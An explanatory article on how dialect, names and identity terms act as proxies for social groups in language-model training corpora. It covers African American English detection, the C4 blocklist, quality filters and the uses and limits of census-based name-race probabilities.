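# How dialect, names and identity terms carry social disparities into language corpora

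## What makes a dialect, a name or a word a proxy for a social group?

Language models learn from text that comes mostly from the public web. This text seldom records who wrote it, but it contains clues about social groups. Grammar may point to a writer's region or ethnicity, a surname may point to a caste or religion, and a word such as "Muslim" or "Bengali" names a group directly. Researchers call these clues proxies and use them to study whether some groups fare worse than others in the training text, and whether models then treat those groups worse. Most of this work concerns English and the United States. For other languages and countries, researchers often lack basic tools such as public statistics on names or software that recognises local dialects.

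### How text becomes training data

A corpus is a large collection of text, but linguists use the word more specifically. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a corpus as a sample of texts from a variety of language, which can be anything from English as a whole to the speeches of a single politician. By this definition, every corpus represents the language of a particular person or group, even if no one chose them deliberately.

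A pretraining corpus is the text from which a language model first learns to predict words. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. Developers filter the documents they collect, using rules or small models to choose which ones to keep.

The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a good example because their developers published the data and the steps used to prepare it. They started with 252.6 billion web documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Rules removed spam, adult sites, very short or long pages and repetitive text, and a classifier removed pages that weren't in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. The developers then added academic papers, code and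 some smaller sources, and chose how much of each source to use, for a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. None of the steps they describe takes account of who wrote a document.

Fine-tuning follows pretraining. It is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and it turns a general predictor of text into a model that follows instructions.

The meaning of "bias" is less settled. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never specified the harm or who suffers it. Even the work on "racial bias" covered different problems, including models that associate African American names with unpleasant words and software that scores tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. (African American English, or AAE, is the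 rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use.) Thirty of the papers cited unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, yet only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The rest dealt mostly with how systems portray groups, or how well they work for them.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, such as when a filter removes a larger share of one group's pages. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "social bias" for unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. Calling a disparity a bias therefore also requires an argument about where it came from.

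### Dialects, names and identity terms

A proxy is a feature of text that correlates with membership in a social group without defining it. Fairness researchers use various proxies when they have no demographic records, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that the groups they infer this way may not match the real ones. In text, the usual proxies are dialect, personal names and identity terms, the three that Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) list for India in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*.

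Grieve and colleagues define a dialect as a variety used by people of a certain social background, such as a region, class or ethnic group. They distinguish it from register, which depends on the situation. A speaker of AAE may write "she be working" (meaning that she usually works) to a friend but use the standard variety, the form that schools, government and publishing favour, in a job application. A search for AAE features will therefore find this writer's message but miss the application.

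According to *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a name both identifies a person and places them in social categories that matter locally. Most societies give boys and girls different names, and South Indian names often show caste. These associations vary by place. For example, Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany.

An identity term, such as "Dalit" or "Muslim", names a group directly but is still only a proxy for it. "Bengali" may refer to a people, a language or a tiger, so a search for the word also finds passages that have nothing to do with the group.

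Proxies also differ in whom they identify. Dialect points to the person writing, while an identity term points to the people written about, and may appear more often on a hostile page than in the group's own writing. A name in a byline points to the author, but a name in the body of an article points to someone the author mentions. Counting the word "Dalit" in a corpus therefore shows how often people write about Dalits, but very little about how much Dalits themselves have written.

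In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters for gender. They trained separate classifiers to identify the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who wrote it. The classifier for writers was 78% accurate on average, but only 47% accurate when used to identify the gender of the person described. Accuracy fell much less in the other direction, with the classifier for the person described scoring 70% on its own task and 68% on writers. Still, a researcher who confuses the two roles can learn almost nothing about the gender they meant to measure.

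### Missing writing, skewed descriptions and lower scores

A group's writing may be missing from a corpus because its members published little online, because the collectors overlooked what they did publish, or because a filter removed it. Filtering is the easiest of these causes to study, but only if one knows who wrote the pages. Lacking author records, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, on which people and organisations describe themselves. They then applied ten filters to pages from the same sites. One widely used set of rules, first written for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia. The gap between occupations was larger, with 16% of counsellors' pages removed and 42% of jewellery designers'. Lucy and colleagues suspect that sites built around pictures fare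 worse because the filters assess only text. The regional gap probably understates the problem, because the team started with pages that another program had already classified as English.

A group may also be present but described in a skewed way. Dinan and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies and, for each common verb, adjective and adverb, divided its frequency in biographies of one gender by its frequency overall. "Presiding" and "oversee" ranked near the top for men, and "pregnant", "blonde" and "sexually" for women. Wikipedia also supplied about ten times as many labelled examples about men as about women. That disparity is separate, because adding more biographies of women in the same style would not change how women are described. The list for women also includes "steamed", "towed" and "aground", presumably because English writers often call a ship "she" and the proxy therefore counted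 some ships as women.

Finally, people or programs may give a group's language worse scores. Examples include the offensiveness ratings of AAE tweets that Blodgett and colleagues mention, and any measure of text "quality" that marks a dialect down. The text may stay in the corpus with a worse label, but developers often use such scores to decide what to remove.

Grieve and colleagues expect a model trained on little of a group's language to work less well for members of that group. They expect a different harm when the training data contains skewed portrayals of the group, because the model may repeat the stereotype to any user. These predictions are reasonable given how models learn, but only tests on models can confirm them.

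### Why most bearers of a "typical" name can be outsiders

Suppose group A makes up 20% of a population. Three in every 1,000 members of A have a certain name, compared with one in every 1,000 other people. The name is three times as common in A, so it seems a fair sign of membership.

Now take 100,000 people. A has 20,000 members, of whom 60 bear the name. The other 80,000 people include 80 bearers. That makes 140 bearers in all, and only 60 of them belong to A. Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of the name given the group into the chance of the group given the name, gives the same result:

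P(A | name) = P(name | A) × P(A) / P(name) = (0.003 × 0.2) / (0.003 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8) = 0.0006 / 0.0014 ≈ 43%

Most people with a name can be outside the group it supposedly indicates. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), a study of software that strips names from medical records, treats the "race" of a name as the expected identity of someone who has it, given how common the name is in each group.

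How strongly a name indicates membership in a group depends heavily on the group's size. If A were half the population, a person with the same name would have a 75% chance of belonging to A. In a corpus, the relevant size is A's share of the people who appear in it, which may be far from its share of the population. If members of A wrote only 5% of the documents, a byline with that name would belong to one of them about 14% of the time. The proxy is therefore weaker where the group is under-represented, which is a problem because researchers most want to study those cases.

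Turning probabilities into labels adds more error. Gautam and colleagues give the example of a researcher who records every Miaoran as a woman because a tool rates the name as 60% female. In the example above, the same practice would label all 140 bearers of the name as outside A, including the 60 who belong to it. Dropping ambiguous names instead changes who is left in the data. Keeping the 43% as a weight gives better totals (43% of 140 is 60) if the group sizes are right, but it cannot show whether any one person belongs to A.

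Errors are also more common for some groups than others. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared the output of name-based software with the stated identities of nearly 20,000 social science authors, most of them in the United States. The software misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55–75% of the time, compared with under 10% for those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean.

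### Why deleting one clue leaves others

Deleting names does not fully hide people's social groups, because other features correlate with the same groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose records don't mention skin colour. The bank's software learns that people from a certain postcode often default on loans. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the software sorts applicants partly by race. Legal scholars and computer scientists call this "redundant encoding".

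Weak clues can combine into strong evidence. In the previous example, one clue that is three times as common in A raised the probability of membership from 20% to 43%. A second clue of equal strength would raise it to 69%, and a third to 87%, if the clues are independent of each other within each group. Real clues, such as a person's languages and festivals, usually overlap, so each adds less. Because of this overlap, removing one clue may barely affect how well an observer can guess the person's group.

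In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from nearly 400,000 online biographies. They then trained classifiers to guess gender, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The classifiers reached 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing, helped by words like "husband" and "mother". The researchers also plotted every word's correlation with gender and found so many other correlated words that deleting them all "would not be feasible".

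Later experiments with language models and job applications gave stronger results, but under more artificial conditions. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 4,000 nameless résumés for Singapore and varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models recovered ethnicity with scores of 0.925 to 0.997 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. For one model, removing hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference, but removing languages as well lowered the score from 0.972 to 0.130. The researchers removed languages last and never tested the other clues without them, so this result doesn't show that only languages matter.

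Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, closed that gap by giving all 620 of their Australian résumés the same line about languages. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. Accuracy depended on how obvious the hints were. With the plainest hints, every model was right every time, and with the faintest, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. A model that can identify a background doesn't necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on hiring scores, whereas Tan and colleagues found that models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

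Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from real job profiles, changing only the applicant's name. After they removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, a simple classifier could still tell men's résumés from women's with 67% to 88% accuracy across the three main models, largely because the models used the neutral word "Fachkraft" (specialist) more often for women. Deletion nearly worked for résumés written under German and Turkish names, which the classifier told apart with 50% to 52% accuracy, hardly better than chance. However, the profiles were identical apart from the name, so any difference in languages or interests had to come from what the models added. ChatGPT sometimes listed Turkish as a mother tongue, but this was not enough to lift the classifier above chance. Résumés that real applicants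 write about their own lives may differ more.

A recruiter can hide the name on a job application and keep the qualifications, but dialect is part of the sentences in a training corpus. To remove every trace of it, a developer would have to rewrite or discard what its speakers wrote.

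## How much dialect text do training corpora contain, and what removes it?

Few web pages state what dialect they are in, so researchers must detect dialect text before they can count it. Most of this work concerns African American English (AAE). Linguists have described AAE in detail, and US census data on where Black Americans live help researchers find samples of it. Researchers have found very little AAE in training corpora. A widely used filter removes pages labelled as AAE far more often than other pages, although many pages with that label contain no AAE.

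### How AAE differs from the standard variety

In AAE, the "be" in "she be working" marks something that happens regularly, and linguists call it habitual "be". Speakers may drop the copula, the form of "to be" that links a subject to what follows, as in "he at home". "Done" can mark a completed action ("I done laughed so hard"), "gone" or "gon" can mark the future, and one clause may contain several negatives ("none of my cars ain't rented"). Online, many writers spell words the way they say them, writing "dey" for "they" and "iont" for "I don't".

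People learn a dialect from those around them and may keep using it to show where they belong. Because many Black Americans live and socialise mostly with one another, features of African American English correlate with being Black. The correlation is loose because some speakers of the dialect aren't Black and Southern white English shares some of its features. Speakers also use different features depending on their region and class.

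### From geotagged tweets to a dialect score

The main counts of AAE in training corpora rely on a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013, of which about 90 million had coordinates inside a US census "blockgroup", an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The census reports the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in each blockgroup.

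The researchers averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets. Someone who sent half their tweets from an area that was 80% Black and half from one that was 40% Black would get 60%. The researchers did not ask users about their race, and Blodgett and colleagues call the result only a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. After they dropped retweets, tweets with links and users with 1,000 or more followers, 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users remained.

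The model then learned four word lists, one for each census group. Each list gives every word a probability. The model treats a tweet as a mixture in which each word comes from one of the lists, and it guesses the list for each word in turn. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the guess follows this rule:

P(list k) ∝ P(word | list k) × (n_k + 10 × π_k) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them the model currently assigns to list k, and π_k is the author's census percentage for group k. The first factor is high if the word is common in list k. The second is high if the author tweets from areas where many people in group k live, or if the model has assigned many of the tweet's other words to list k.

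The researchers chose the number 10, which makes the neighbourhood count as much as ten words would. The average tweet in their samples had only 9.4 words. As the model went through all the words 300 times, those common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods gradually moved to the African American list and drew in other words from the same tweets. By the end, "iont" was 931 times as likely under the African American list as under the others.

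A text's AAE score is the estimated share of its words that come from the African American list. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains that a tweet can score high because of its words or because of where its author lives. A web page has no coordinates, so only its words can raise its score. For new text, Blodgett and colleagues start with equal weights for all four groups.

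To check the classifier, they compared 830,000 tweets from users with high AAE scores against 7.3 million from users whose writing matched the white list. Habitual "be" was 12 times as common in the AAE set, future "gone" 14 times and completed "done" 9 times. They didn't test the dropped copula, as in "he at home". The classifier can't detect it directly because it processes words one at a time, and each word in that phrase is ordinary.

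The classifier therefore recognises AAE mainly by vocabulary and spelling. This works on Twitter because people who write "iont" also tend to use AAE grammar. Even on Twitter, the three constructions were most common in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, and less common above that. The highest-scoring tweets were shorter, which may explain the drop, but the same pattern appears more strongly on web pages.

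### AAE in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran this classifier on 12 open pretraining corpora. They labelled a document as AAE if its AAE score was higher than its scores for the other three groups. They used a 250 GB sample of each of the four largest corpora.

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
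| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (baseline) | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is a baseline because its developers kept only pages that a classifier rated as educational. About nine in a million of its documents are labelled AAE. RedPajama-v2 is at the other end, at 0.18%, because its developers left most filtering to its users. That figure is one of the least certain. Its 99% confidence interval is plus or minus 0.09 points, and dividing the number of labelled documents by the sample size gives 0.39%, perhaps because the researchers averaged over files of different sizes.

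Deas and colleagues conclude that AAE is under-represented compared with the US population. Black Americans are roughly 13% of that population, a far larger figure than AAE's share of the documents, but a share of people is not directly comparable to a share of documents. Companies and people outside the United States write much of the English web, and speakers of AAE often write in the standard variety. The document count also leaves out long pages with only a few lines of AAE dialogue. The right comparison would be with AAE's share of all public writing in English, but no census of that writing exists.

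The classifier also has no category for English from outside the United States, so it assigns a Nigerian or Indian page to one of four American groups. C4 has few such pages to begin with. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up where 175,000 of its pages were hosted, and 51.3% were in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote, but probably not by enough to close the gap. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) extended the question from pretraining data to tokenization and model output.

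### How many of the labelled pages really contain AAE?

Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics to read 1,054 of the documents the classifier had picked out of C4. The annotators mostly agreed with each other on whether a text had features of AAE (Cohen's kappa was 0.747, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but they often disagreed with the classifier.

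The following table multiplies the number of C4 documents in each score band by the share in which annotators found AAE.

| AAE score | Documents | Annotators found AAE | Estimated documents with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
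| All | 60,204 | 42% | about 25,300 |

About 42% of these documents contain AAE. An unweighted average of the five percentages would be 34%, because it would give the 120 documents in the top band as much weight as the 41,930 in the bottom one.

The documents that the classifier scored highest for AAE were the least likely to contain it. Many were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A classifier that scores each word separately gives its highest scores to pages full of distinctive words, even if those pages have no sentences.

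The 42% is a rough estimate. The researchers oversampled high-scoring texts because earlier studies had often used 0.8 as the cut-off. Their sampling plan took only a tenth of the texts, or about 105, from the 0.5–0.6 band, which accounts for three quarters of the estimate. Even if those 105 texts were a random sample of the band, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. A quarter of the texts came from pages that C4's developers had removed, where AAE was more common, so the rates may be a little high for C4 itself.

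A bigger problem is that the table leaves out most of the labelled documents. A document is labelled AAE when AAE scores highest of the four groups, which can happen at well under 0.5. Of the 280,604 C4 documents labelled AAE, about 220,400 scored below 0.5, and the annotators read none of these. The share of all AAE-labelled documents that contain AAE could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if none of those scoring below 0.5 do, to 88%, if all of them do.

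The classifier also misses some AAE, especially when the spelling is standard or only part of a page is in the dialect. Nobody checked how often this happens in the hundreds of millions of documents with other labels, so the true share of AAE in C4 could be lower or higher than the 0.07% in the first table. Statistical methods can correct for such errors, but they need a random sample that includes documents the classifier did not label as AAE.

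### Lyrics, advertising and imitation

Even the text that contains AAE may be a poor guide to how its speakers write and talk. Deas and colleagues searched the labelled documents for passages that also appear in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. About 12% of the labelled documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with a song. They regard this as a minimum, because their collection was incomplete and different spellings of the same line don't match. The method can also overcount, since eight tokens may just be a common phrase. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but a model that learns AAE largely from them learns a distorted version of ordinary conversation.

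The annotators also judged whether a native speaker had written each text. Of the C4 texts with AAE features, about 49% looked as if a native speaker had written them, 36% looked machine-made, and 15% looked like other people's imitations. The imitations included companies' social media posts, such as one that told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link, and forum posts that exaggerated AAE features.

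Annotators can be wrong about this. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators judged 21% of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or probably not human, though 51% is well above that rate.

Some texts were in varieties other than AAE. The annotators recognised one as Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAE. One of the "hip hop lyrics" the paper quotes ("Catch am, catch am!") looks like Nigerian Pidgin.

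The paper's most striking finding has weak support. Annotators rated 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a language model to produce, but they didn't agree on which texts these were. Kappa was 0.188 for appropriateness and -0.021 for stereotypes, the latter no better than chance. The researchers didn't define either term in detail because they wanted personal views. Each pair of annotators also shared only about 14 texts for these questions, so the kappa values are imprecise. The percentages show that native speakers often object to this material, but three other annotators might give quite different figures. In the published abstract, which is more careful than the earlier one, Deas and colleagues write that the texts "may be perceived as inappropriate".

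### The C4 blocklist

Google researchers built the C4 corpus from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used it to train the T5 models, and several later corpora include it. Among other steps, they removed every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The filter ignores context, so it removes a medical page that uses the word "sex" as well as pornography.

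Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step to see what it had removed. They sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, health, law or politics.

They then searched for 22 kinds of identity term and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Mentions of sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of those with "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those with "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled documents were therefore ones the list was meant to remove, but many were unobjectionable.

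The blocklist includes a reclaimed form of a racial slur that some Black speakers use among themselves. Using the 2016 classifier, Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist removed 42% of AAE documents and 32% of those in "Hispanic-aligned" English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The Hispanic figure is less reliable because Blodgett and colleagues, who built the classifier, weren't sure what it had learned for that group.

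Deas and colleagues found a similar result in newer counts. The blocklist reduced the number of AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%, and the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%. Both teams used the same classifier, so the gap between 42% and 37% probably reflects small differences in how they ran it.

Annotators judged that many of the removed documents were not AAE, but they found AAE more often in the removed documents than in the ones that stayed. The loss of real AAE may therefore be greater than 37%. The blocklist also changed which features remained. Deas and colleagues used a second program to detect 17 grammatical constructions. The dropped copula was the most common of these before the blocklist was applied and much less prominent afterwards. Since speakers from different regions and classes use different features, the blocklist may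 have affected some groups of speakers more than others.

The blocklist explains only a small part of why C4 has so little AAE. Without it, the share of documents labelled as AAE would be 0.11% instead of 0.07%. Earlier steps had cut 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million, and nobody has counted how much AAE they removed.

One of these steps kept only pages that a language detector gave at least a 99% probability of being in English. Blodgett and colleagues had tested a different detector, langid.py, on tweets. It classified 13.2% of AAE tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of white-aligned ones, though nearly all of these tweets were English. When the researchers combined langid.py with their own classifier, it recognised 99.5% of AAE tweets from the following year as English, up from 80.1% with langid.py alone. Web pages are longer than tweets and give a detector more text to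 classify, so the gap in C4 may well be smaller.

Researchers still test the C4 blocklist on newer data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared seven filtering strategies by counting how many named people from different groups each one removed from Common Crawl samples. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the C4 list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl and collected 72,659 that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. By contrast, a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people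 (5.7%).

These percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they show which groups each filter tends to catch, but not how much of all writing about transgender people or women it would remove. Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including one about how doctors examine warts. But the researchers chose many of the sentences because automatic systems disagreed on them, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower.

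### How "quality" filters favour some writers

Besides using blocklists to identify bad pages, many developers train a classifier to identify good ones. What the classifier learns depends on the examples they give it.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Their classifier's positive examples came from Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, and its negative examples were random pages from Common Crawl. It used single words and pairs of words to tell the two sets apart, and classified 91.7% of test documents correctly. A page's "quality" score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page came from the positive set.

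To see whose writing scores well, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched each school to census data. An article about the footballer Colin Kaepernick's deal with Nike scored 0.99, while a cheerful interview with a student about to graduate scored 0.001.

Much of the difference came from topic and style. Among opinion pieces, articles about the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and sports articles 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

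Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. When the researchers held the other factors constant, a school in a fully rural county scored about 7 points lower than one in a fully urban county. A rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees added about 1 point to the score, as did a doubling of home values. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

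The study found no significant effect for the share of Black students. It also didn't measure dialect, and school newspapers are probably mostly in the standard variety. It is therefore evidence about class and place, and citing it as proof that the GPT-3 filter discriminated against AAE goes too far. Even the effects of class and place are hard to separate, because the variables correlate with one another. The effect of home values disappeared when the researchers added race to the model, and the rural effect disappeared when they added the Republican share of the vote.

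The study makes a more convincing case that the filter did not measure quality. News from unreliable outlets scored about as well as news from reliable ones, and one article containing COVID misinformation scored 0.98. Scores for essays from an English exam varied far more with the question set than with the examiners' marks. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel in a group averaged 0.05. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poems scored lower than fan fiction.

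Many newer filters still compare pages with a trusted source, as GPT-3's did, while others are trained on a language model's ratings. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for instance, was trained on ratings of educational value by Meta's Llama 3. Developers are also applying such filters to text in other languages, as in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), whose evaluation includes regional and cultural bias.

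Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers, comparisons with trusted sources and ratings by language models. They compared 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that had an AAE score of at least 0.8 with an equal number that had a white-aligned score of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained on examples of good text that came at least partly from Wikipedia.

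This result is weaker than it first appears. In C4, annotators found AAE in less than a third of the documents with scores above 0.8, and many of the rest were lists of names and search terms. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have given many of its pages low scores because they were junk. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters favour longer text. The researchers compared average scores, which don't show how many pages a developer would remove at a given cut-off.

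A second test used text that is more reliably AAE: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters scored the conversations above the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This suggests that the filters' scores depend strongly on the type of text. The test can't show a penalty for dialect because it had no counterfactual pairs, in which the same conversation appears in both AAE and the standard variety. The higher scores for conversations also have little practical effect, since web crawls contain few transcripts of everyday speech. Deas and colleagues think that the choice of sources may affect how much AAE a corpus contains more than the filters do.

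### What filtering gains and what it costs

Developers have good reasons to filter. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), over half of the documents in corpora that combine several sources have at least one duplicate, and some contain email addresses, IP addresses or toxic language. Filtering can also remove some bad portrayals of AAE speakers. In the study by Deas and colleagues, the blocklist removed many of the texts that annotators found inappropriate or stereotyped.

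Not all AAE speakers want models to write in AAE. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in the standard variety. A model still has to understand AAE when people use it, which probably requires real examples in its training data. But Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAE without its speakers' consent could harm their privacy.

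The strongest objection to the current filters is that they remove too much harmless text. Developers sometimes notice this when it affects text they need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that standard rules, similar to those for DeepMind's Gopher, would remove 80–88% of the tokens in the developers' web pages on science, code and mathematics. That was about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all their data. They therefore sorted pages by subject and used different filters for each subject. Developers could do the same for dialect, for example by setting separate cut-offs for pages that contain AAE, although they would need a better classifier than the one from 2016.

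The Beam team also uses a formula to judge whether a filter is worthwhile:

e(F) = (average quality of what the filter keeps − average quality of the whole pool) / share of tokens removed

A little algebra shows what this rewards. If r is the share removed, the formula is equal to:

e(F) = (average quality of the whole pool − average quality of what the filter removes) / (1 − r)

The result is positive whenever the removed pages have below-average quality scores. Suppose the average page scores 0.50, while AAE pages score 0.40 and make up 0.1% of the tokens. A filter that removed all the AAE and nothing else would get 0.10 / 0.999, or about 0.1, while one that removed pages at random would get 0. The AAE filter would look like an improvement, and a filter that removed the same amount of spam with the same scores would get the same result.

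## What do personal names reveal, and why are some names poorly represented?

Names are easier to find in a corpus than dialect, and in the United States public records show how common many of them are in each racial group. Researchers therefore use names to test whether employers or language models treat groups differently. But names can also indicate class, age and migration history. Language models' tokenizers often keep a common name as one token but split rarer names into pieces. They split Black-associated names much more often than White-associated ones, even after researchers control for the name's length and how many people have it. How much this affects the way models treat people is still unclear.

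### Where the probabilities come from

To link names to groups, researchers need records that contain both. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of surnames with at least 100 bearers, which cover about 90% of the population. It had no such table for first names until April 2026, when it released one with 53,616 names, as Dasanaike and Imai (2026) describe in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*.

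An earlier paper, *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018), listed 4,250 first names from mortgage applications. About 82% of the applicants were White and only 4% were Black, so for many names, a list like this overstates the share of people with that name who are White.

*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2022) uses voter files from six Southern states that ask voters about their race. For each name, it counts the voters in each racial group and calculates both P(race | name) and P(name | race) from the counts.

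*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (2023) includes 136,000 first names. The first version of the dataset had about a million, but the researchers removed names that appeared fewer than 25 times to protect people's privacy. Four people can be enough to keep a name, because the researchers pooled seven files per state from 2018 to 2021 and anyone who stayed registered throughout counts seven times. About 43% of the first names appear between 25 and 49 times, which could mean as few as four to seven people, so the probabilities for these names are rough.

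The result also depends on who keeps the records. The surname Locklear is common in the Lumbee tribe of North Carolina. The census lists about 73% of people with this surname as Native American, but the voter files list nearly all of them as White or Black.

Studies of lending and health usually estimate a person's race by combining their surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Web pages seldom give an address, so someone studying a corpus usually has only the name, and the lists that link surnames to race cover some groups less well than others. Dasanaike and Imai found that the 2020 surname list lacks the names of 16–18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida, compared with 6–11% of white voters. Many of the missing names are common in immigrant communities but rare nationally.

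When a name is poorly represented, Dasanaike and Imai predict race from similar names. *ℓBISG* (2026) tests name lists written by a language model. Using such lists to study what models have learned about names would be circular. Researchers in some other countries, such as India, compile their own lists.

### What a threshold does to the sample

Many studies keep only names for which P(race | name) is above a threshold, often 50% or 90%. Four surnames from the 2010 census show the effect of this cutoff. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (Wei, Carvalho and Stamper, 2024) gives the figures for the first three, and *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) gives those for Washington.

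| Surname | People | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 2,442,977 | 23% | 71% |
| Johnson | 1,932,812 | 35% | 59% |
| Williams | 1,625,252 | 48% | 46% |
| Washington | 177,386 | 92% | 5% |

About 2.2 million Black Americans have one of these surnames. A 50% threshold labels everyone called Smith or Johnson as White, including about 1.2 million Black people, and drops everyone called Williams. A 90% threshold drops all three names. Both thresholds label only the Washingtons as Black, about 7% of the Black people in the table.

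The surname Washington is a much stronger clue that someone is Black than Williams is, but nearly five times as many Black Americans are called Williams. Wei and colleagues therefore chose surnames by P(name | race), which favours names that many members of a group have. The drawback is that most people with the surnames they selected first for the Black group aren't Black.

Kozlowski and colleagues found the same problem among 1.6 million scientific authors based in the United States. Every method they tried with a 90% threshold severely undercounted Black authors compared with a method that used the probabilities as weights. They had no record of the authors' self-reported race, so the weighted totals are only the best available estimate.

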